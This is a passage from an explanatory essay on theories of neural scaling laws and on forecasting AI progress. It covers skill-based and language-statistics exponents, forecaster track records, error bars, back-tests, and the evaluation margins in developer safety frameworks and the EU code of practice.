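Suppose predicting text requires the kth most common skill with a frequency proportional to 1/k^z. A model with room for n skills learns the n most common ones. If each use of a missing skill adds the same amount to the loss, the reducible loss is proportional to the total frequency of the missing skills. Summing 1/k^z over every k above n shows that this total is roughly proportional to 1/n^(z−1). If the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its parameter count, the exponent for model size is z − 1.

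With z = 4/3, the exponent is 1/3, which is close to the measured values for language models. The loss then falls like this:

| Skills learned | Reducible loss left | Share of that removed by the next skill |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 3% |
| 100 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 3.9% | 0.003% |

A network acquires each skill in a single jump, but by the thousandth skill the jumps are too small to see in the total loss. A smooth loss curve is therefore compatible with sudden gains in arithmetic. Ganguli and colleagues had described this combination a year earlier without giving a mechanism.

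The theory also links the exponents for parameters and data, which are independent in the Chinchilla formula. If a model needs a certain number of examples of a skill to learn it, learning the kth skill takes an amount of text proportional to k^z. With D tokens, a model therefore learns about D^(1/z) skills, and the exponent for data is (z − 1)/z. The exponent for parameters, α, then determines the exponent for data, which is α/(1 + α).

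This is a good test, and the theory does rather badly on it. Hoffmann and colleagues' α of 0.339 implies a data exponent of 0.253, not far from their fitted 0.285. But the corrected constants from the Epoch AI replication imply 0.258, while the replication's fitted value is 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports more generally that the theory predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. Its alternative, in which skills are learned one after another, makes the two exponents equal. This fits published results better, although its proponents don't claim that it fully describes scaling.

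Both versions give an exponent of zero when z = 1, meaning that loss hardly falls. Word frequencies fall off at roughly this rate (Zipf's law), so skill frequencies must fall more steeply. To check, Michaud and colleagues sorted language models' predictions into skills by comparing gradients, the adjustments that training would make to the parameters for each prediction. They tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills fell at roughly the rate implied by the measured scaling exponent. But Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the same loss data and found that the original fit had left out the floor. Including it nearly doubled the exponent, so the skill frequencies may have matched an incorrect value.

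If the theory is right, forecasters could use it to estimate when models will learn a particular skill, which a loss curve doesn't show. They would need to know how often the training text requires that skill and when models learned a more common one. With z = 4/3, a skill required a tenth as often as another takes about 5.6 times as many parameters and ten times as much text to learn. However, it is hard to identify a skill before any model has it, because the sorting method works on models that are already trained.

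### Predicting an exponent from the text

The most direct attempt to calculate an exponent comes from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They use two properties of text, γ and β. (Neither letter has the meaning here that it has in the Chinchilla formula.)

The first property, γ, describes how quickly uncertainty about the next word falls as context grows. A reader can guess the next word better from the previous fifty words than from the previous one alone. A larger γ means that uncertainty falls faster with added context.

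The second, β, describes how quickly the connection between two tokens fades with distance. For each distance n, Cagnetta and colleagues count how often each pair of tokens occurs n places apart, subtract what chance would produce, and measure the strongest pattern that remains. The larger β is, the faster that pattern weakens. The exponent then follows in four steps:

1. With n tokens of context, the uncertainty about the next token is above its floor by an amount proportional to n^(−γ).
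2. The correlation between tokens n places apart is proportional to n^(−β).
3. A dataset of P tokens gives estimates of these correlations with random errors of about 1/√P, just as P tosses of a coin give an estimate of how fair it is. A model can use a token n places back only if the correlation is stronger than the error. Setting n^(−β) equal to P^(−1/2) gives the longest usable distance, n* ∝ P^(1/(2β)).
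4. Substituting n* for n in the first step gives a reducible loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

On this account, more text helps mainly by letting a model use context from further back. In TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, β is 0.88. Ten times the text therefore makes the usable context about 3.7 times as long, which lowers the reducible loss by about 35%.

The fourth step assumes that a model soon learns to make good use of whatever context it can reach. If that learning is slower, with an exponent δ below γ/(2β), then δ determines how fast the loss falls. Cagnetta and colleagues checked the assumption on TinyStories, where the losses for contexts of up to 12 tokens fell faster than it requires. They expect it to fail for shallow networks.

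They then trained models from scratch on different amounts of text from TinyStories and from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured exponent (95% interval, first eight points) | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

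The agreement is impressive for a formula with no adjustable constant. The TinyStories result is stronger evidence, because the WikiText prediction allows any value from about 0.12 to 0.17 and the WikiText value of γ is based on three points. But the measured exponent on TinyStories also falls as the fit includes more of the curve, to between 0.149 and 0.175 over twelve points.

A model's loss follows a different curve when it sees 5 tokens of context than when it sees 50. The theory also predicts that all such curves will fall on a single line if each is rescaled using γ and β, and on both datasets they roughly do. The Llama-style models on TinyStories were an exception, because their curves lined up best with a β of about 0.65. That value would give an exponent of 0.25, but the models' total loss still fell at a rate consistent with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

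A forecaster can get β by counting tokens, but there are too many possible contexts to get γ by counting. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated γ from the losses of a model trained on the largest available dataset. Different architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. A forecaster still has to train one good model before making the prediction, but doesn't have to train a whole series.

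The tests also cover a small range. The GPT-2-style models had between 98 million and 600 million parameters, and the experiments were designed so that the amount of text, not model size or compute, limited performance. The usable context reached only a few tens of tokens, about the length of a few sentences. Frontier models train on trillions of tokens and can process more than 100,000 at once, and nobody knows whether the same two statistics still control the loss at that scale.

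### Exponents that don't depend on the data

A group at MIT has a very different explanation, in which the scaling exponents come from how language models work. The explanation has separate parts for training time, network width and network depth.

A language model's final step, softmax, turns a score for each token into a probability. It raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results. To give one token nearly all the probability, the model must score it much higher than the rest. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds that this requirement is enough to produce a power law.

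Let s be the typical spread of the model's scores. A model with widely spread scores hesitates only when the top few are nearly tied, and the chance of a near tie is roughly proportional to 1/s. So is the reducible loss. Training increases s at a rate set by the slope of the loss, which is proportional to 1/s². If the spread doubles, it grows only a quarter as fast. A quantity that grows at a rate of 1/s² increases as the cube root of time, so

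reducible loss ∝ 1/s ∝ τ^(−1/3)

Here τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The exponent does not depend on the text, as long as the true token probabilities are peaked, with a few tokens much more likely than the rest. The result holds only in the middle of training, when the scores have spread out but are still well short of the values needed to match the true probabilities.

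To test this on real models, Liu and colleagues followed the loss of the Pythia models, whose developers published copies saved throughout training. The exponents were close to 1/3, and after subtracting a constant for each model, the curves for different sizes fell on one line. OLMo models gave similar results. But the spread of scores in Pythia stopped growing partway through training, while the loss kept falling at the same rate. The derivation doesn't cover that case. Liu and colleagues think the parameters were still turning in the right direction without getting larger, but they have only a rough argument for why this should also give 1/3.

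The part about width concerns how many things a model can represent at once. A model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many more concepts, in a space with only a few thousand dimensions, a number called its width. At most m directions can all be at right angles to each other in m dimensions, so the representations overlap, which researchers call superposition. If many directions are spread evenly through the space, the average squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m. Liu and colleagues treated this overlap as the source of the loss and predicted in 2025 that the loss would fall as 1/width. Across four families of language models, they measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, which is close to 1 but more than two standard errors below it.

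This result came from a toy model that could represent every feature with some overlap. In a version that kept only the most common features, the exponent again depended on the data and was about z − 1, as in the theory of discrete skills. The two theories therefore describe different regimes of the same toy model. Even with strong overlap, the exponent depended on the data when the feature frequencies fell steeply enough (z above about 1.5). Tokens have a z close to 1, which favours the fixed exponent if tokens are the right features to count.

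A matching exponent doesn't establish the mechanism. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that the measurements concern the last layer and don't show what controls the loss in the rest of the network. It suggests testing whether interference predicts how changing the width or the feature frequencies affects the loss.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that loss falls roughly as 1/depth. The likely reason is that many layers do similar work and average out each other's errors. This fits experiments in which models still worked after researchers deleted or reordered some layers. If each layer instead took its own small step in one smooth process, the loss would fall as the cube of 1/depth.

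Liu and Gore combine these results. The number of parameters, N, is roughly 12 × width² × depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, both grow as the cube root of N, so the extra loss from finite model size falls as N^(−1/3). When a model sees each piece of text once, training time is roughly proportional to the amount of text, D, so the extra loss from finite data falls as D^(−1/3). Together, these give an exponent of 1/6 for compute. Better data or a better optimizer should change the coefficients but not this exponent.

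Their formula also distinguishes between models of the same size, which the Chinchilla formula treats alike. When compute is used optimally, half of the reducible loss comes from limited training, a third from limited width and a sixth from limited depth. A developer who increases the number of parameters tenfold by adding layers alone should therefore remove only 15% of the reducible loss. Growing width and depth together, on the same text, should remove 27%. This forecast is testable, and it matters in practice because Liu and colleagues observed in 2025 that models between about 70 billion and 700 billion parameters had grown mainly in depth.

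### Power laws from data without power laws

Theories based on skills or language statistics attribute the power law in loss to power laws in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether power laws in the data are necessary by training small networks on data without them.

They drew a random network of 8,192 points with about 53,000 links, and generated sequences by moving from each point to a randomly chosen neighbour. A two-layer Transformer learned to predict the next point. Nothing in the layout or the sequences follows a power law, but the loss did, as far as they could tell. A power law fitted the results much better than an exponential curve did, with a squared error about 7 times smaller for model size and 24 times smaller for data. (They don't report comparisons with other curves that bend in similar ways.)

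Next they made the data gradually more like English. The simplest version used only the probability of each token given the one before. Later versions used text generated by Transformers with one and two layers, and the last used real web text.

| Training data | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Word pairs from English | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer model | 0.55 | 0.47 |
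| Text from a two-layer model | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| English web text | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

These results don't fully fit either side's account. They show that a power law in loss doesn't require power laws in the data, which supports the MIT group's general picture. But the exponent for parameters fell by about half as the data became more complex, which is inconsistent with a fixed exponent. The exponent for data hardly changed among the four kinds of language-like text, as a fixed exponent would suggest, but it stayed near 0.5 instead of 1/3.

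Some of this may come from the design. The networks always had two layers, so making them bigger only made them wider. If loss falls as 1/width, the exponent for parameters should be between 0.5 and 1, depending on how much of the network consists of the table that represents tokens. Most of the values fit that range. But when Barkeshli and colleagues trained on English with a more standard way of setting initial values and learning rates, they got 0.35, which doesn't. (They also changed the length of context and the batch size, so the set-up as a whole may account for the difference.)

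They also raise a more basic problem, which is that the exponent for data may depend on model size. When they refitted the Chinchilla data separately for each model size, the exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, and the fit was much closer than with one exponent for all sizes. The separate fits would be closer in any case because they have many more constants. But if the exponent does vary with model size, a theory that derives a single exponent is explaining an average across sizes.

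### Does new data change the exponent?

Cagnetta and colleagues predict that switching to text with different statistics changes the slope of the scaling curve, while Liu and Gore predict that it changes the height but not the slope. A forecaster has to know which is right before using an old curve for a new mixture of text. If the slope stays the same, a few small runs on the new text are enough to find the new height and floor. Otherwise, the forecaster needs a new series of runs.

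Existing results don't settle this. Hestness and colleagues found exponents from 0.07 to 0.35 across applications, but the architecture and the error measure changed along with the data. Han and colleagues found the same slope after altering text reversibly, which is consistent with both theories if the alterations didn't change the text's statistics.

Liu and Gore suggest that both accounts may be right about different stages of training. Early on, a model's probabilities are fairly flat and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the probabilities become peaked and the exponent settles at 1/3. That is possible, but the two groups also measured different things. Cagnetta and colleagues trained a separate model for each amount of text and recorded the lowest loss it could reach, while the MIT group followed single runs over time.

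The floor may also account for some of the gap. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted straight lines to their learning curves on logarithmic axes, apparently without subtracting a floor. Leaving the floor in makes an exponent look smaller than it is. A true exponent of 1/3 would look like 0.185 if 56% of the loss were reducible, and like 0.141 if 42% were. Ignoring a floor would also produce a downward drift like the one on TinyStories, but so could a limit on usable context.

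A decisive experiment would use artificial languages in which researchers can set γ and β separately. Cagnetta's co-author Matthieu Wyart and others have used such languages in smaller studies. Researchers could make three languages for which γ/(2β) is 0.15, 0.33 and 0.50, publish their predictions, and then train the same deep architecture on each, with enough parameters that only the amount of text and training time limit the loss. The language-statistics theory predicts that a hundredfold increase in text will leave 50%, 22% and 10% of the reducible loss, respectively. The fixed-exponent theory predicts about 22% for all three.

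The languages would need peaked probabilities, because the fixed exponent applies only to those. They would also need a floor that is known rather than estimated, which is easy here because the researchers write the rules that generate the text. The researchers should vary the number of training steps and the amount of distinct text separately, by repeating text in some runs. If the exponent for distinct text followed γ/(2β) while the exponent for training time stayed at 1/3, each theory would be right about a different quantity. If the slope within a single run changed from one value to the other as the scores spread out, Liu and Gore's compromise would be correct.

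### What the theories add to a forecast

A useful theory would fix the exponent in advance, show where the law ends, and connect loss to performance on tasks. The four theories compare as follows:

| Theory | Exponent in advance | Where the law ends | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data geometry | Only with an independent measure of d, which is hard to get for text | When the amount of data becomes the limit | No |
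| Discrete skills | Only after finding the skills in a trained model | When skill frequencies stop following a power law | Gives an order in which skills should appear |
| Language statistics | Yes, on two small datasets | When usable context stops growing, or correlations fade at a new rate | No |
| Fixed exponents | Yes, the same values for all peaked text | When the model's scores approach the spread that the text calls for | No |

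The two theories marked "yes" have different strengths. One predicts an exponent of 1/3 for every dataset, which is usefully easy to refute, but researchers had measured exponents near 1/3 before anyone derived that value. The language-statistics theory predicts a different exponent for each dataset, and its predictions were about right for two of them, though only at a small scale. Neither theory gives the coefficients or the loss floor, so a developer still has to fit those to training runs before using the exponent to forecast loss.

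Some predictions of where a scaling trend will end are more specific than anything one could get from a loss curve. In WikiText, correlations between tokens start to fade at a different rate beyond a distance of about 32 tokens. If the language-statistics theory is right, the scaling exponent should change once models have enough text to use context longer than that, and one could estimate how much text that would take. Cagnetta and colleagues' datasets were too small to reach that point. Correctly predicting this break would be the best evidence so far that a theory can do something extrapolation can't, because a sharp break doesn't show in the runs before it.

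The fixed-exponent theory predicts that as a model's scores approach the spread that the text requires, the remaining training loss will fall exponentially, which is faster than a power law. Nobody has shown how close current models are to that point. Liu and colleagues also suggest that a model that didn't have to choose among the whole vocabulary at once might escape the slow power-law regime, so a change in architecture could change the slope.

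Current theories are least useful for predicting performance on individual tasks. The skills theory predicts the order in which skills appear but doesn't identify the skills. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes each task by how strongly the right output depends on different features of the input, and uses that description to work out what a trained model can and can't do on the task. Averaging these descriptions over all the tasks in the training data gives a loss formula with the same three parts as Chinchilla's. In principle, one set of measurements could provide both the loss curve and the limits on each task. Applying this approach to a frontier model would require measuring those dependencies across the whole training mixture.

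Neither the Chinchilla formula nor any of these theories has a term for reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. Liu and colleagues (2025) thought it plausible that the gains from longer reasoning are related to the limits set by depth, but didn't develop the idea into a formula.

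## How to forecast when the cause of a trend is unknown

Nobody can use these theories to predict the test scores of next year's models, but companies and governments still have to plan for those models. Since 2021, several groups have collected forecasts of AI progress and later published how they compared with the actual results. We can therefore check how large the errors were and whether extending the trend would have been more accurate.

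### What forecasters expected and what happened

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, started a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems that his group had released. The best score at the time was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the actual figure was 50.3%, a level they hadn't expected until about 2025. They also expected 57% on MMLU, where the best system got about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. But progress was somewhat slower than they expected on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures.

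The contest's website limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU, but it explains little of the miss on MATH. Steinhardt paid a second group, which had a good record and no such limit, to forecast the MATH score for 2026, and 50.3% was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. Google published its 50.3% on the day the question closed. The best score before then was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if Google had published a day later.

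A more recent miss is harder to measure. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But as a reader pointed out under the institute's post, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and no earlier model had solved more than one. A model that could solve 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty, and the chance that at least one of several such models would do so is higher. The experts' forecasts were probably too low, but 15 problems are too few to show by how much.

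Forecasters did better on 2025 as a whole. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of whom were fairly new to AI work and tended to expect fast progress.

| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
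| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

(The starting values leave out OpenAI's o3, which raised FrontierMath to 24% and SWE-bench Verified to 72%.)

The revenue question shows that extending a trend can fail too. The starting figure was a few months old, and the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which from $6.4 billion gives at most $19 billion, but it grew nearly fivefold. Forecasts have continued to be too low since then. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reports that their January prediction of how much the time horizon on software tasks would grow that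 year already looked clearly too low by early March.

### Forecasters against a trend line

In 2021, forecasters had too little data on MATH to extrapolate a trend, because the benchmark was new and researchers had tried only a couple of models on it. A commenter on Steinhardt's post suggested looking instead at how scores had risen on other benchmarks soon after their release. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The commenter picked this single example after the MATH results were known, but a full list of such cases might have persuaded forecasters to give high scores more probability.

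When a trend exists, forecasters struggle to do better than extending it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, including subject experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions with known answers. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but not clearly more accurate than the trend rule.

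This result covers much more than AI, including nuclear weapons and carbon capture. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The participants were again too cautious about AI progress. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened on four AI benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6%. They were too optimistic about green technology, with median forecasts of $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram for hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024, when it actually cost $7.50.

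Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made a cleaner comparison using energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They tested experts against two kinds of fitted trend, cost over time and cost against the amount installed. For each of six technologies, they produced forecasts as of various past years and compared them with the costs observed in 2019. The trends' central forecasts were closer to the true costs, and their ranges included those costs more often. The experts' ranges were generally narrower. But every method underestimated progress for almost every technology, probably because, as they suggest, policies and market forces had changed the energy sector.

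A forecaster should start from the trend line if there is one and depart from it only for a stated reason, which knowledge of the field can supply. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) points out that participants in a forecasting contest once predicted an MMLU score of 72.5% for the next year, when combining two existing models would already have achieved about 74.2%. Steinhardt's own forecasts that year were good. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

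### Error bars from past technologies

A trend forecast should include an error range, but the usual method makes that range too narrow. People fit a straight line to the logarithm of a price or a score and use the scatter around the line as the error. This assumes that each deviation is temporary and that the price or score will return to the line the next year.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat progress as a random walk with drift instead. Let y be the natural logarithm of the quantity. At each step it changes by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation K:

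y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + shock

Here every shock is permanent. A lucky year raises the starting point for all later years. The error of a forecast τ steps ahead then has two parts:

1. The τ shocks still to come have a combined variance of K²τ.
2. Nobody knows μ, so the forecaster estimates it as the average change over the last m steps. That average has a variance of K²/m. An error in the slope grows in proportion to the distance, so after τ steps its variance is K²τ²/m.

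Adding the two gives

variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

With K = 0.5 and five past steps, the forecast errors grow like this:

| Steps ahead | Variance from new shocks | Variance from the uncertain slope | Standard deviation | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.58 | 4.9 |

Suppose the quantity has doubled each year on average. The central forecast for three years ahead is 8 times today's value, with a one-standard-deviation range of 2.7 to 24 times and a 90% range of 1.3 to 48 times. If K also has to be estimated from the same five changes, the 90% range widens to 0.8 to 83 times, which includes no growth. For forecasts more than five years ahead, a period longer than the record, most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the slope.

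Five data points are too few to estimate K reliably, so Farmer and Lafond pooled data from 53 technologies. For each point in the past, they used only the data available by then to forecast later costs. After rescaling, the errors for different technologies and forecast lengths roughly followed one distribution. The pooled errors include several cases in which a trend changed slope. They estimated about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. The sample may make technology in general look better than it is, because people are more likely to keep price records for products that survive.

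This statistical model suits trends over time, such as METR's time horizon. METR's older trend underpredicted the February 2026 measurement by a factor of nearly four, an error of 1.3 on the logarithmic scale, or 2.4 standard deviations in the first row of the table. So either K is larger than 0.5 for AI, or the slope had changed. The statistical model suits a developer's loss curve less well. Each training run starts afresh, so random variation in the small runs doesn't carry over to the large one and shocks don't accumulate, though the effect of a break in the curve could.

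### The chance that the trend breaks

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough starting figure for that chance. Suppose a trend has some fixed but unknown probability of surviving each step, and before looking at the record we consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n survivals in a row, the probability that it survives the next k steps is

(n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

The loss curves in the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues spanned about seven factors of ten. With n = 7, the probability that the trend continues without a break for the next factor of ten is 8/9, or 89%, and for the next three it is 8/11, or 73%. The choice of unit makes little difference. Counting the same range as about 23 doublings gives 88% for the next factor of ten.

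The larger problem is that the steps are not independent trials. One group of researchers measured those seven factors of ten with one architecture, one kind of text and one way of tuning. If the law held for the first three, it was already very likely to hold for the next four under the same conditions, so the seven successes are weaker evidence than seven independent ones would be. The risk also differs between steps. A developer with enough fresh text for one more tenfold increase faces little risk from repeating text in that step and a lot in the one after. The rule doesn't account for such knowledge, so a forecaster who has it should adjust the rule's estimate.

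Trends over time have a worse record. If we count METR's series as seven years with one change of slope, the same reasoning gives a probability of (6 + 1)/(7 + 2), or 78%, that the slope won't change in the next year. The remaining 22% covers changes in either direction, and the one change so far was an acceleration, so the chance of a slowdown is less than 22%.

### Hiding the largest models

A forecaster can also measure how well a method has worked on the curve being forecast. In a back-test, the forecaster hides the results from the largest models, fits the curve to the rest, and predicts the hidden results.

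Suppose a developer has trained five models, each with ten times the compute of the last, and measured losses of 3.70, 3.12, 2.70, 2.41 and 2.23 nats. A power law with a floor, fitted to the first four, predicts about 2.20 for the fifth, an error of 0.03 nats. A forecast of no improvement would have missed by 0.18, six times as much. If the developer fits the curve to only the first three models, it predicts about 2.18 for the fifth, an error of 0.05. A forecast for a sixth model would then need a range of at least 0.03 nats either way.

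A forecaster who tries ten formulas and reports the one that best fits the held-out model has used that model to choose the formula, so it no longer provides an independent test. Lourie and colleagues avoided this by dividing their models into three groups, with the smallest for fitting, two middle sizes for comparing methods, and the largest for a final test. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of each run cut the squared error on the largest model by 98%. Forcing the exponents for parameters and data to be equal slightly improved the prediction for the largest model but worsened it for the middle sizes, so a developer couldn't have known in advance whether to do it.

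One can also hide models by date, as Zhang and colleagues did with their limits on benchmark scores. They suggest using the check as an alarm. Of 200 new models, about four should score above a limit that only the top 2% are meant to exceed. If 20 do, developers have probably found a better way to train, and the old curve is out of date. (Many open models are variants of the same base model, so a smaller excess could be one lucky family.)

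Back-tests only cover conditions that have already occurred. For example, the mistaken 2020 advice on model size was based on small models. Holding out the largest of them as a test would probably not have exposed the mistake, because the same bias affected them all.

### Averaging over curves and theories

Several formulas often pass the back-test but disagree about what comes next. Choosing one throws away the disagreement, which is useful information. *The structure of technological learning* makes this point about equipment for producing hydrogen, where equally defensible forms of learning curve gave materially different costs at the same learning rate.

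The two curves from the earlier invented example, one with a floor and one without, predict 2.41 and 2.38 nats at ten times the compute, and 1.95 and 1.62 nats at 10,000 times. If their back-test errors were 0.01 and 0.02 nats, the common rule of weighting each curve by one over its squared error would give weights of 80% and 20%, and average forecasts of 2.40 and 1.88 nats. The spread between the curves adds a standard deviation of 0.01 nats to the first forecast and 0.13 to the second, on top of each curve's own error. Averaging therefore matters little at ten times the compute, and at 10,000 times its main benefit is that the wider uncertainty reflects the forecaster's not knowing the floor.

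Averaging forecasts reduces error only if their errors differ. If the errors of two forecasts have the same standard deviation and a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has a standard deviation √((1 + ρ)/2) times as large. With ρ = 0 it falls by 29%, and with ρ = 0.9 by less than 3%. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that forecasts based on time and on production usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts. Curves fitted to the same training runs probably do too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends comparing independent trends, such as compute, benchmark scores and time horizons, and being more confident when they agree. But the same spending drives all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

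Theories are useful here because they can explain why forecasts differ. A developer about to change the training text could give equal weight to the fixed-exponent theory, under which the slope stays the same, and the language-statistics theory, under which it has to be recalculated. If the two forecasts are close, the dispute doesn't matter for that run. If they are far apart, it is worth paying for a few small runs on the new text.

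### Saying what is held fixed

Many arguments about whether a forecast came true are about what it assumed, since scores obtained under different conditions can all be accurate. When the second year of Steinhardt's forecasting contest ended, the best eligible score on the MATH benchmark was 69.6%. The paper that reported it also reported a higher score, which didn't count because the researchers had trained on data that the rules excluded. Soon afterwards, GPT-4 scored 84.3% using a program that ran code, but this didn't count either because the rules didn't allow a calculator.

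A conditional forecast states its assumptions before its prediction. For example, a forecaster might predict that if the developer trains a model with ten times the compute, using the same optimizer and the same mixture of text, with no more than four passes over that text, there is an 80% probability that the loss on a named set of unseen documents will be between 2.38 and 2.44 nats. A forecast of a task score should also specify the amount of reinforcement learning, the amount of reasoning allowed per question and the harness.

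A forecaster who attaches conditions to a forecast can excuse any failure by finding a condition that didn't hold. Publishing a probability for the conditions as well prevents this. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that the company keeps its method. The chance of a score above 80% is 60% if it does, and 90% if it switches to a better kind of reinforcement learning. The overall forecast is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 69%. Afterwards, anyone can see whether the forecaster misjudged the trend or the company's choice of method.

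Steinhardt did something close to this for MATH. He listed the possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better ways of prompting for step-by-step reasoning, and guessed how much each would add. The list let him find his mistakes later. He had forgotten that larger models usually train on more text, and that the next model to set the record might lack the last one's advantage of training on a large amount of extra mathematical text.

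Experts may also be better at judging the conditions that shape a trend than at predicting its outcome. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each unit needs customising, and researchers then look up how fast costs fell for past technologies with similar ratings. For wind and two kinds of solar power, between 83% and 100% of the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs. Nobody seems to have tried the equivalent for AI tasks, but experts could judge whether a program can check the answers, how long the task takes a person, and how hard companies are trying to improve AI performance on it.

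### Margins in safety frameworks and the EU code

AI developers' safety frameworks deal with uncertain forecasts mainly by testing often. The early versions set the gap between tests in effective compute, which is the compute that a fixed older method would need to match a new model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for new evaluations after every twofold increase, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 after a fourfold one, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for one every sixfold. (All three companies have since revised these documents.)

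Testing only at these multiples relies on a forecast that not much can go wrong between tests. Suppose performance on a dangerous task follows the kind of curve that Krajewski and colleagues fitted, and each tenfold increase in compute halves the negative logarithm of the score. A model that scores 10% at one test would score 15% after a doubling of compute, 22% after a fourfold increase and 26% after a sixfold one. If the developer thinks the danger begins at 25%, it has to set its warning threshold below 10% when it tests after every sixfold increase, while 10% is just low enough when it tests after every fourfold increase. DeepMind planned for this with early-warning tests that would trigger before a model reached the dangerous level.

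Tracking compute alone would have missed the gains from better training after pretraining. Anthropic's policy therefore also required a new assessment after six months' worth of such improvements, and DeepMind aimed for one after every three months' worth. Anthropic also asked its staff to forecast informally whether further training before the next round of tests would raise the results.

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter commits them to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached, and to state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and joint forecasts. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable,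 they have to leave a safety margin for improvements after the assessment, for tests that failed to bring out everything a model can do, and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Checking past accuracy in this way amounts to a back-test. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, so a developer with a narrow forecast can justify a small one.

Without an explanation for a trend, the forecast should have a wide range both above and below it. A forecaster who doesn't know why the trend holds doesn't know what would slow it down or speed it up, and the breaks in METR's trend and in Epoch AI's index were both accelerations. The missing theory is therefore not a reason to expect scaling to fail soon, though some people treat it as one. Moving the centre of the forecast requires a specific cause, such as AI systems that do AI research or a shortage of new text.

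The width of a forecast can change a decision even if its median stays the same. Suppose a company needs six months to build safeguards against some ability, and its median forecast is that the ability will arrive in twelve. If the standard deviation of the logarithm of the arrival time is 0.3, the chance that the ability arrives before the safeguards is about 1%. If it is 0.8, the chance is 19%. The chance that the ability takes more than two years also rises from 1% to 19%, but the company still has a much stronger reason to start on the safeguards now.
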